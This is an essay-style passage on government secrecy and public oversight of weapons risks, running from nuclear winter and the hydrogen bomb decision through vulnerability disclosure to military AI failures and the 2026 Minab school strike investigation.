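Governments had studied the effects of nuclear explosions for more than 35 years before anyone published a serious estimate of what the smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued in the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues took up the idea in *Science* in December 1983. They estimated that a 5,000-megaton nuclear war could cool continental interiors to between −15 and −25°C, and called the result "nuclear winter".

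This is a systemic risk in the strict sense, because it would come from hundreds of fires acting together on the atmosphere, and no test of a single weapon could reveal it. Nobody had the job of looking for it, either. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden showed that American war planners left fire damage out of their calculations for decades. They had built their methods around blast, which they found easier to predict, and they treated fire as too uncertain to count.

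Secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission. The scientists needed no classified data to make the first estimates, and an open study by the National Academy of Sciences in 1975 had overlooked smoke too. Some of the scientists also had ties to the government. Three of the five worked for NASA, where they had studied dust storms on Mars, and Turco worked for a defence contractor. They brought knowledge from another field and were free to apply it to a question that weapons agencies had not set. After they published, Congress required the Pentagon to report on the subject, and in 1985 the Pentagon acknowledged that serious climatic effects were possible.

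The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warming influence of the oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and concluded that the cooling would be much milder. The original team revised its estimate in 1990, putting the average summer cooling at 10 to 20°C over land in the northern middle latitudes, which would still ruin harvests.

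Scientists still disagree about how nuclear war would affect the climate. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues found with a modern climate model that smoke from a full-scale war could cool the planet for years. A team at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would lift far less soot into the upper atmosphere than Robock's group had assumed, and would have little effect on climate. The dispute is mainly about how much material in a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and each side can challenge the other's assumptions because both publish them.

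### The hydrogen bomb decision

The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is a test case for the public's claim to judge such decisions. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American officials had to decide whether to urgently pursue a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against it that October. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote that the weapon was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". On 31 January 1950, after taking advice from a committee of three officials, President Truman ordered the work to continue. The scientists' report remained secret until 1974.

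In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) argue that a public debate might well have delayed the hydrogen bomb without endangering the country, and that without one the world lost a chance to ban such weapons. They think secrecy could have protected little, because Soviet physicists already knew that fusion powers the stars.

Their prediction is hard to support. The secrecy was incomplete, since a senator mentioned the project on television in November 1949 and newspapers discussed it before Truman decided. Opinion polls soon afterwards found most Americans in favour. A Soviet agreement was also unlikely in the view of the historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who doubts that Stalin's government would have supported international control of atomic weapons in the 1940s (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, *Roundtable Review 15-11*, 2023). Two insiders, Fermi and Rabi, had stated the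 moral question as clearly as any outsider could have, and they lost the argument.

The case for asking the public holds even if the public would have made the same choice. Citizens would pay for the hydrogen bomb and live under the threat of Soviet ones, but they did not have their own government's best arguments against it. Even a full American debate would have left out some of the people most exposed, such as the islanders and Japanese fishermen caught in the fallout from the 1954 Bravo test, who had no vote in the United States.

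### Cleared substitutes for the public

Governments often answer that they already have independent critics who can see the secrets. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's book on the double black box, calls the people who check the executive on the public's behalf "secrecy surrogates". How well they can do this depends on who chooses their questions and who they are allowed to tell the answers to.

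JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who meet each summer to study technical problems for the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies. The members choose new members themselves and keep their university jobs, so telling a sponsor that its idea will not work does not end their careers. Because they have clearances, they can examine test data that other professors cannot see, which makes them good at catching errors. They are less useful for neglected questions, because agencies commission most of the studies. In one exception, in 1966, four members alarmed by talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam studied the idea on their own initiative and concluded that it would hurt the United States more than it helped. Their report did not become public until 2003.

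Cleared experts are not allowed to publish what they learn, but they can sometimes negotiate a public version. In 1985 a group assembled by the American Physical Society began to study laser and particle-beam weapons for SDI, with access to classified information. According to Lubkin (1987), in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the group submitted what it regarded as an unclassified report in September 1986, and in December the SDI office replied that it considered about half the text classified. The scientists went through it with officials paragraph by paragraph and replaced many of the disputed passages with their own calculations or references to open literature. Lawyers and classification officials from several departments then read all 800 pages. The group refused to accept the censored version it received in March 1987, and officials restored some of the cuts before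 publication in April.

The group's main conclusions survived. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis reported in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. They estimated that it would take a decade or more of research just to make an informed decision on whether such weapons could work. They also reported that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser, but that nobody had proved it could become a useful weapon. This was close to what Woodruff had wanted to tell Nitze more than two years earlier. The Physical Society had commissioned the study itself, with the Pentagon's encouragement, and the physicists had enough standing to refuse a version they disliked.

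Congressional committees have more power than any group of advisers, because they can question officials in closed hearings, demand documents and refuse to fund a programme. But Deeks writes that even when the right committees gain access to highly classified programmes, they struggle to understand complex technology, and that before mid-2023 Congress was "woefully undereducated about AI". A member who learns something alarming in a closed briefing usually can't consult an outside engineer about it or explain it to voters.

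Committees can send auditors instead, but auditors may not be able to settle a scientific dispute. In its 1988 review of the X-ray laser, GAO used the laboratory's official statements as the standard for comparison and did not try to determine whether they were correct. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), a congressman later demanded that GAO retract the review as biased, and GAO refused. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the published version replaced the important figures with vague phrases in brackets.

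Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine. A 1978 law lets them see almost any record, and they report both to the head of the agency and to Congress. They are well suited to checking whether a test office followed its rules or a contractor falsified a result, but they seldom ask whether a weapon that meets all its requirements could interact dangerously with someone else's. Their independence has limits. The defence secretary can stop an investigation to protect national security, though Congress must be told. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

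All these bodies can catch errors, and they have much better data than outsiders, but none can fully replace outsiders in raising new questions. Their members come from a few fields and mostly work on what a sponsor or a law requires. This matters for military AI because much of the relevant knowledge is in universities and companies. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI researchers have been largely isolated from discussions of how to govern military AI, while militaries worry that they lack AI expertise. Giving more of these researchers security clearances would help, and placing assessors inside AI companies might too, but cleared experts cannot consent to a risk on behalf of a public that has not heard of it.

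### What outsiders get wrong

Outsiders who lack data can be confidently mistaken. Outside physicists were right to doubt the X-ray laser weapon, but one of their objections was wrong. When a magazine leaked the first results in 1981, they doubted them partly because the reported pulse lasted about a nanosecond, at least a thousand times longer than they expected. George Chapline, one of the laser's inventors, later explained to Hecht that the bomb had kept supplying energy throughout the pulse.

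Insiders may also challenge outsiders' calculations in ways the public cannot easily assess. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* reported that Wood and another weapons scientist had claimed the physicists' 1987 study contained errors of up to a factor of 100. Both critics worked at laboratories with a stake in SDI, which is a reason to check their figures but not to dismiss them.

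Some outsiders are also drawn to the most frightening version of a result. Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke did not rise high enough, and the effects stayed mostly within the Gulf region. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake in print, whereas a secret forecast that failed might have left no public record.

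Even accurate criticism can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. Mitchell (2000), in *Placebo Defense*, harshly criticizes how the Army defended its Patriot figures after the war, but reports that Postol saw a good argument for keeping quiet during it. Israelis under attack believed Patriot was protecting them, which made it easier for their government to stay out of the war, as the United States wanted.

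## When does secrecy reduce danger?

Postol's argument for silence applied to a six-week war, but governments want to keep other facts secret for decades, often with good reason. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the decision to classify any fact should weigh its value to hostile countries against its value to the United States if people could share it. Quist's *Balancing Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* traces the later history of that principle. A 1978 presidential order directed officials to release some secrets when the public interest outweighed the damage from releasing them. The next order, in 1982, dropped the test because judges had begun using it to second-guess agencies. The order now in force allows such releases only in "exceptional" cases.

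### Designs and weak points

Publishing a nuclear weapon design would help people who want to build one and do almost nothing to help others protect themselves, since nobody can alter a city to withstand the explosion. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, offers the Smyth Report as a warning. The American government published this history of its wartime atomic bomb project in August 1945, after officials had decided that it gave away nothing vital. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies, and the historian Michael Gordin thinks it may have been the Soviet bomb project's most important American source. Gordin adds that Soviet scientists would otherwise have had to write their own guidebook, so secrecy would have delayed them but not stopped them. With a weapon this destructive, even a delay is valuable. Secrecy also does fairly little harm to safety if the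 designers' own engineers can see everything, as Sandia's could when they searched the stockpile for faulty switches.

Keeping a fault secret can protect a system's users until someone repairs it, because adversaries read public audits. Boyd notes that when an al-Qaeda affiliate published an account in 2010 of its attempt to blow up two cargo aircraft, it referred to a report by congressional auditors on cargo inspection.

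Knowledge of an enemy's faults needs protection too. In 1943 Andrew May, an American congressman, told reporters that Japanese depth charges were exploding too shallow to sink American submarines. Charles Lockwood, the admiral who commanded the Pacific submarines, later blamed the remark for the loss of ten boats and 800 men. Historians have not established that the Japanese navy heard of it, but if it had, resetting the depth charges would have taken little effort.

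AI faults can be unusually easy to exploit and hard to remove. Researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a recognition program mislabel it, and that the same altered image often fools other programs trained on similar data. An enemy who learned of a weakness like this in a targeting aid could use it against every copy, and retraining the aid on that example might leave many similar weaknesses in place. But an enemy can also look for such weaknesses by practising on its own software.

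According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, an American judge in 2005 allowed the government to withhold test data, minimum detection rates and false alarm rates for airport explosive detectors because releasing them would expose weaknesses in security. An outside engineer would need the same figures to assess whether the detectors worked well.

Uncertainty can discourage an attack. Boyd describes research on car theft which found that a visible steering lock sends thieves to the next car. A hidden tracking device reduces theft across an area, because thieves can't tell which cars have one. Micah Lowenthal applied the finding to radiation detectors at borders. If smugglers know which crossings have detectors, they can use the others. An army might likewise benefit if its enemy doesn't know which of the army's drones can see through camouflage.

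### The mosaic argument

According to the mosaic argument, officials should withhold facts that are harmless alone but could reveal a secret when combined. The 2009 order lets agencies classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the legal test for classification. Courts also consider what an adversary could learn by combining a released fact with already public information. In a 2017 case, the State Department argued that an expert on American diplomacy could predict which country belonged in a gap in an alphabetical list, and the court agreed.

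Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) separates the observation that small facts can add up to a large one from the use people make of it. The observation is uncontroversial, but it doesn't settle which facts a government should hold back. Pozen studied the theory's legal history in 2005. He called the theory "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could disprove, according to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*. An agency can say that naming the other pieces of the mosaic would give the secret away, which leaves a judge with little to test. Almost any fact could also be part of some mosaic, so the theory could be used to justify withholding almost anything.

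This matters especially for systemic risk because safety researchers have to combine facts the same way spies do. In the earlier hypothetical about ten units, an enemy who obtained the pooled fault records could see the design flaw as clearly as a safety office could.

AI makes the argument stronger. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, points out that language models learn to predict missing words, which is roughly what an analyst does with a blacked-out document. Klein, a former chair of the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism, expects adversaries to train models on leaked and stolen American documents. The models could then notice habits in how officials write about certain programmes, and work through far more material than human analysts could. Black boxes help them because the size of a box shows roughly how long the hidden text is. A document that is safe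 to release today may also be vulnerable to next year's models. The Pentagon used a version of this argument in 2026 when it withdrew 25 years of weapons test reports from public view, as reported in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

Klein based this concern on how the models work and had no known case of one uncovering a secret this way. He thought most of their guesses might be wrong, but that a few good ones would justify the effort. Models have become far more capable since he wrote, so the concern deserves more weight now. It applies more to newly released material than to material that has been public for years, which an adversary could already have copied.

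Even so, Klein thinks it would be "deeply misguided" to release dramatically less. He would have agencies test documents against their own models before release. He would also have them replace the black boxes over redacted text with short descriptions in brackets, as two Canadian review bodies do. He considers an old proposal by William Colby, a former CIA director, to publish what citizens need for political decisions and withhold technical detail. He doubts officials would keep to that distinction, because they would be tempted to call borderline cases technical. The proposal would be particularly bad for the study of hazards, since much of the evidence about a hazard is technical detail.

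AI can also help officials release records. By August 2024 the State Department had used it to review more than 450,000 old diplomatic cables. In 2017 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in guidance that eliminating all risk was "not an acceptable basis" for classification guides, which means that a conceivable risk alone does not justify secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the principle but complained that the guidance gave no examples of information that officials should release despite some risk.

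### Promises to witnesses

Some kinds of confidentiality increase what an organisation learns. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally runs two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, although the promise does not protect a witness who lies. A separate board collects evidence for legal purposes and writes a public report. It receives the factual evidence, such as flight data, but not the confidential statements. A mechanic who skipped a step can therefore admit it to the safety board without the admission being passed to a prosecutor.

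The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). A pilot injured while ejecting had sued the makers of his equipment, and they requested the confidential statements under the Freedom of Information Act. The court let the Air Force withhold them. But the privilege also covers the safety board's conclusions about an accident's cause, so bereaved families and outside engineers may never see them.

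Civil aviation protects witnesses but publishes more of what it learns from them. In 1974 TWA flight 514 crashed near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Ritterson and Casagrande explain that a United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided a similar accident a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the rest of the industry.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting system for incidents and mistakes, however minor. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported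 it within ten days.

Ritterson and Casagrande note that the airline accident rate fell to about a third of its early 1970s level. They describe this as a correlation with the reporting system, which can't explain the whole decline. After the same crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

These arrangements hide who made a mistake, or limit how others may use the admission, so that the lesson can reach the people who need it. Classification restricts who can learn the lesson and does little to protect the person who reports the mistake. An officer who describes an embarrassing fault in a Secret document may still suffer for it. A secret programme could combine both kinds of secrecy by promising witnesses protection and sending the findings to every cleared team with similar equipment.

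### A worked decision

Suppose a weapon has a fault with a 5 percent chance of causing an accident each year. The army can keep the fault secret and leave it unrepaired for ten years, or disclose it and repair it after one year. Disclosure creates a 20 percent chance that an enemy exploits the fault before the repair. The chance of at least one harmful event is 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

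| Choice | Calculation | Chance of harm within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secret, never repair | 1 − 0.95^10 | 40% |
| Disclose, repair after one year | 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) | 24% |
| Disclose, repair impossible, enemy has one year to exploit it | 1 − (0.95^10 × 0.80) | 52% |
| Disclose, repair impossible, enemy can exploit it every year | 1 − (0.95 × 0.80)^10 | 94% |
| Keep secret, repair after one year | 1 − 0.95 | 5% |

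If a fault cannot be repaired, keeping it secret is better than disclosing it, even if the enemy would have only a year to use what it learned. If it can be repaired, disclosure is better than a secret nobody acts on, but telling only the people who can repair it is better still. The case for wider disclosure therefore depends on doubt that those people would act without outside pressure. Sandia's 16-year campaign over unsafe warheads is a reason for such doubt.

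The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the enemy has a 20 percent chance of exploiting the flaw every year until it is repaired, disclosure is better only if the repair takes less than about 1.9 years. With a one-year repair, secrecy is better if the chance of exploitation exceeds about 37 percent. The table also gives all harm equal weight, although an enemy would choose the worst moment to strike. If exploitation did twice as much damage as an accident, the expected harm from disclosure would be about 0.05 + (0.20 × 2) = 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.40 from secrecy.

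Other assumptions favour secrecy too much. In the first row, the enemy never discovers the fault on its own. Adding a 5 percent chance each year that the enemy finds and exploits the fault raises the risk from 40 to 64 percent. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2009 that militants in Iraq had exploited such a fault, using $26 software to intercept video from American drones. American officials had known since the 1990s that some drones sent their video without encryption, but they assumed local adversaries wouldn't know how to intercept it.

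Publicizing a weakness does not guarantee its repair either. In 2003 congressional auditors published weaknesses in how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed buyers of radioactive material. Boyd recounts that four years later, investigators using a sham company and a post office box still obtained a licence. The commission suspended the licensing programme only after that. At the invented rates above, a four-year wait after disclosure would carry a 67 percent chance of harm.

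Boyd prefers the approach of ABC News, whose reporters tested security at university research reactors in 2005. Six weeks before the broadcast, they told the universities and the government what they had found, which left time to improve security and still set a date by which the public would know.

### Why software is a poor model for everything else

Computer security specialists often say that there is "no security through obscurity", while people in wartime were told that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains how both can be right. A hidden trap can work very well against the first attacker, who has no chance to practise. Attackers can easily probe software thousands of times and tell each other what they learn, so hiding its workings protects it less. Military AI could fit either case. An enemy may have few chances to observe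 a targeting aid in peacetime, but in a long war it could test new disguises every day.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that this depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether publication brings more people to work on a solution. It also depends on whether an effective solution exists and how easily it can spread. Software meets these last two conditions well, because a company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers.

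Disclosure is riskier in fields where flaws are harder to fix than in software. In 2003 Matt Blaze described how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key. Owners could not download a fix and would have had to replace their locks. New vaccines take months to develop and longer to distribute, and there is no fix for the danger from a published nuclear weapon design. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against adopting software's rule on disclosure without checking that it fits. Some AI misuse exploits people or institutions, for instance by deceiving them with fake video, and those weaknesses can't be fixed quickly.

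A fault in military AI may still have a partial remedy. If engineers cannot stop the imagined aid from confusing tractors with rocket launchers when the sun is low, commanders can forbid its use at those times. Every crew would have to know about the restriction, but an enemy who learned of it could attack at dusk.

Later work has mostly refined this framework. In 2022 Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which outsiders can use and study an AI system without receiving a copy. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that openly releasing some highly capable models might soon do more harm than good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues replied in 2024 that the right measure is the added risk compared with tools people already have, and they found too little evidence to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. These papers are about releasing models, whereas Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2025 about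 reporting faults. They noted that one flaw may affect several companies' models, so reporting it to a single developer can leave the others exposed. None of this work establishes how a military should treat a fault it cannot fully repair.

### The flaw behind WannaCry

The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could break into foreign computers. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw, for more than five years and had gained a great deal of intelligence from it. After someone stole the tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

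On 12 May, attackers whom the American and British governments later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England.

By Shevlane and Dafoe's tests, early disclosure looks attractive here, since the flaw could be fixed and the fix was easy to copy. But the victims already had 59 days to install it, and the infected British health organisations were running unpatched or outdated versions of Windows. Telling Microsoft years earlier would have given victims much longer, but the NSA would also have lost intelligence whose value outsiders can't judge.

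The case shows that a government cannot count on remaining the only one that knows about a secret flaw. Even if nobody steals the secret, others may find the flaw independently, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. In 2017, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 privately held hacking tools and estimated that each year outsiders discover and disclose 5.7 percent of the flaws such tools exploit. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied publicly reported flaws and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent. Over five years at a constant rate, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw would be about 25 percent at the lowest of these rates and 67 percent at the highest. Using a secret tool can also reveal it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that another hacking group had used a version of an NSA-linked tool a year before the Shadow Brokers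 published it, possibly after observing an NSA attack.

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. Under a charter published in November 2017, representatives of about ten departments and agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users would install a fix, and what the flaw is worth for intelligence or military operations. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but it exempts some flaws that the government learned about under agreements with companies or foreign partners. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had chosen to keep secret in earlier years. It has not published how many it still holds, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly it favours disclosure in practice.

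### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases. In December a US biosecurity advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

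Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories monitoring wild viruses could look for the published mutations and give early warning of a pandemic. Critics replied that few countries with infected poultry could analyse samples quickly enough, and that a vaccine would take months to make. The two sides therefore disagreed largely about whether defenders could act on the findings in time.

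American officials favoured a compromise in which only vetted scientists and health agencies would receive the details. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and recommended publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

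American policy made a compromise harder, because since 1985 it has called for the government to classify federally funded basic research if it needs to be restricted for security reasons, and otherwise to leave it open. Classification would have worked poorly here because foreign laboratories needed the results and a Dutch team had produced part of them. Withholding the papers also would not have prevented an accident at either laboratory, since both already had the virus.

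## What can outsiders learn about how military AI fails?

The dispute over the bird flu papers was about experiments that scientists had already written up in detail. People outside government who study military AI rarely have such complete accounts. The public record in late 2026 consists mostly of official statements that armed forces use AI, press reports based on unnamed sources, and a few performance figures. It includes much more about what the systems do than how they fail.

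Officials sometimes disclose a use of AI because the disclosure helps them. In June 2026 the Trump administration admitted in a federal lawsuit that it had used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*, 2026). The government was defending one of Musk's data centres, so disclosing the AI's military value helped its case in a way that listing the AI's mistakes would not have.

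Performance figures are rarer. The best-known figures are for the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that American forces use to combine intelligence and plan strikes. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved since, so they may not describe the software in use today.

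### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that government secrecy and the opacity of AI both obstruct outsiders and together weaken four checks on government. It becomes harder to establish whether an operation was legal. A lawyer reviewing the imagined targeting aid would want to know which images its developers trained it on, and a private contractor may hold that information. Competence is also harder to judge, because the quality of a commander's decision depends partly on how reliable the aid's advice usually is. Accountability suffers when a mistaken recommendation has passed through a programmer, a procurement office, a commander and an operator, who can all blame one another. Finally, officials have a duty to explain their actions. Classification already lets them avoid explaining many of these in public, and with AI they may be unable to explain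 them even in private.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Patel writes that members of Congress may not know why an AI weapon failed, how much autonomy it had, or whether AI played a part in killing civilians. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate. In Pozen's terms, the software's part in an accident may be a deep secret even when the accident is a shallow one.

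Patel also points out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate". An outsider who learned exactly how an operator had used the software would still have no clear standard for judging that use.

Declassification can remove secrecy but not the opacity of AI systems, though opacity matters less when people have access to a working system. They can measure how often a neural network mistakes tractors for rocket launchers without understanding its internal calculations. Matt Blaze found the flaw in the Clipper chip in much the same way, by observing which inputs a real device accepted. Secrecy makes opaque AI harder to study because it prevents outsiders from running this kind of test.

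### What the disclosure rules leave out

Governments have begun to require disclosure about civilian AI, but the main rules exempt military systems. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. Once the act's rules on high-risk AI apply, companies will have to register most such systems in an EU database and report serious incidents to national authorities. A company that sells image recognition software to both hospitals and an army will have these duties only for the hospital version. The EU justifies the exemption on the grounds that its treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating weapons.

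The White House budget office requires civilian agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told national security agencies to compile annual inventories of AI with a high impact on rights and safety, but Patel notes that it did not provide for publishing them. The memorandum also called for yearly reports from the officials who oversee this AI, with public versions to the "greatest extent practicable", which leaves the agencies to decide how much to publish.

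*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes "internal transparency", which means that a military's own operators understand a system, from "external transparency", which means sharing information with outsiders. Governments commit much more readily to internal transparency, a promise they can keep without publishing anything. Marijan expects any extensive audits to take place inside militaries and thinks outsiders are unlikely to be able to carry them out.

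Public databases of AI incidents cannot fill this gap, since they depend on what journalists and researchers have already found. The small number of military cases they hold is therefore a poor guide to how often military AI fails. Their entries can also overstate the evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and label news reports. Its entry *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) classes the bombing of a school as a harm to which Maven "directly contributed", though the American government had not confirmed this.

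### The missing test reports

Until the summer of 2026, outsiders had one regular official source on how American weapons fail, the unclassified annual reports of the Pentagon's operational test office. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. The reports described how each major programme had performed in realistic tests and what needed fixing. For example, the report for fiscal 2020 showed that the electromagnetic catapults on the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford had averaged 181 launches between serious failures, against a requirement of 4,166.

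The Pentagon then removed 25 years of these reports from public access. According to the OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks*, the stated reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified findings into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. The entry says the official Amy Henninger led the removal. Her concern is a plausible form of the mosaic argument, but the reports had been public for years, so withdrawing them now mainly affects people who did not keep copies.

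*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in August to the reports' withdrawal. They wrote that public reports help ensure that "critical deficiencies are fixed so service members are not harmed or killed". Terrill contrasts the withdrawal with the law that governs the office, which requires an annual report to Congress, including an unclassified version. The law less clearly obliges the Pentagon to keep old reports on its website, so the next annual report will be a better test of whether the office still accepts a duty to the public.

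That report may contain less anyway. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink from 94 people to 46, which leaves fewer people to look for faults.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter but was walled off from it between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

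Nobody has published a complete list of the dead. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the number at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. Iranian officials later said that more than 175 children and teachers had died. According to Egypt Independent, Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, so 168 is the total in one account and the number of children in another. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. In all these accounts, the strike killed more than 100 children.

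Outsiders learned fairly quickly what had hit the school. On 5 March Reuters reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces probably responsible. The Associated Press later used video, other open sources and interviews to reconstruct the attack in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026). But it could not establish how many munitions had struck the building, which it blamed on both the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack.

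The reasons for the strike have taken much longer to emerge. In March a general from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, began an independent investigation. The findings reached Central Command in April, according to a CNN report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June the Pentagon was still in the "final stages" of its investigation, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

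On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to release within a week its findings on the Iran school strike. The senators saw "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" and also wanted a plan to prevent it from happening again, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. On 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

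This is slow by the Pentagon's standards. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American attacks in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and a drone strike in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. The military released a redacted report on the 2015 attack in just under seven months. After the 2021 strike, the Air Force's inspector general publicly presented his main findings within about ten weeks, although the full report stayed classified.

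### What officials have said and what sources have leaked

Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous sources. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), the review found that outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed. The article's headline blames only the AI system, although reliance on Maven was one of three contributing causes in these findings. The review also found that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

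| Question | What officials have said on the record | What unnamed sources have said |
|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us" | US officials told several news organisations that it was an American strike |
| Why did they hit it? | Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base | Planners used outdated intelligence, and commanders bypassed warnings to recheck it |
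| Did staff cuts contribute? | No public finding | Yes, according to the unreleased review |
| Did AI contribute? | The Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny it in March | In March, sources blamed human analysts; in September, sources said the review cited reliance on Maven |
| Is the inquiry finished? | "Ongoing" in July | Investigators submitted findings in April |

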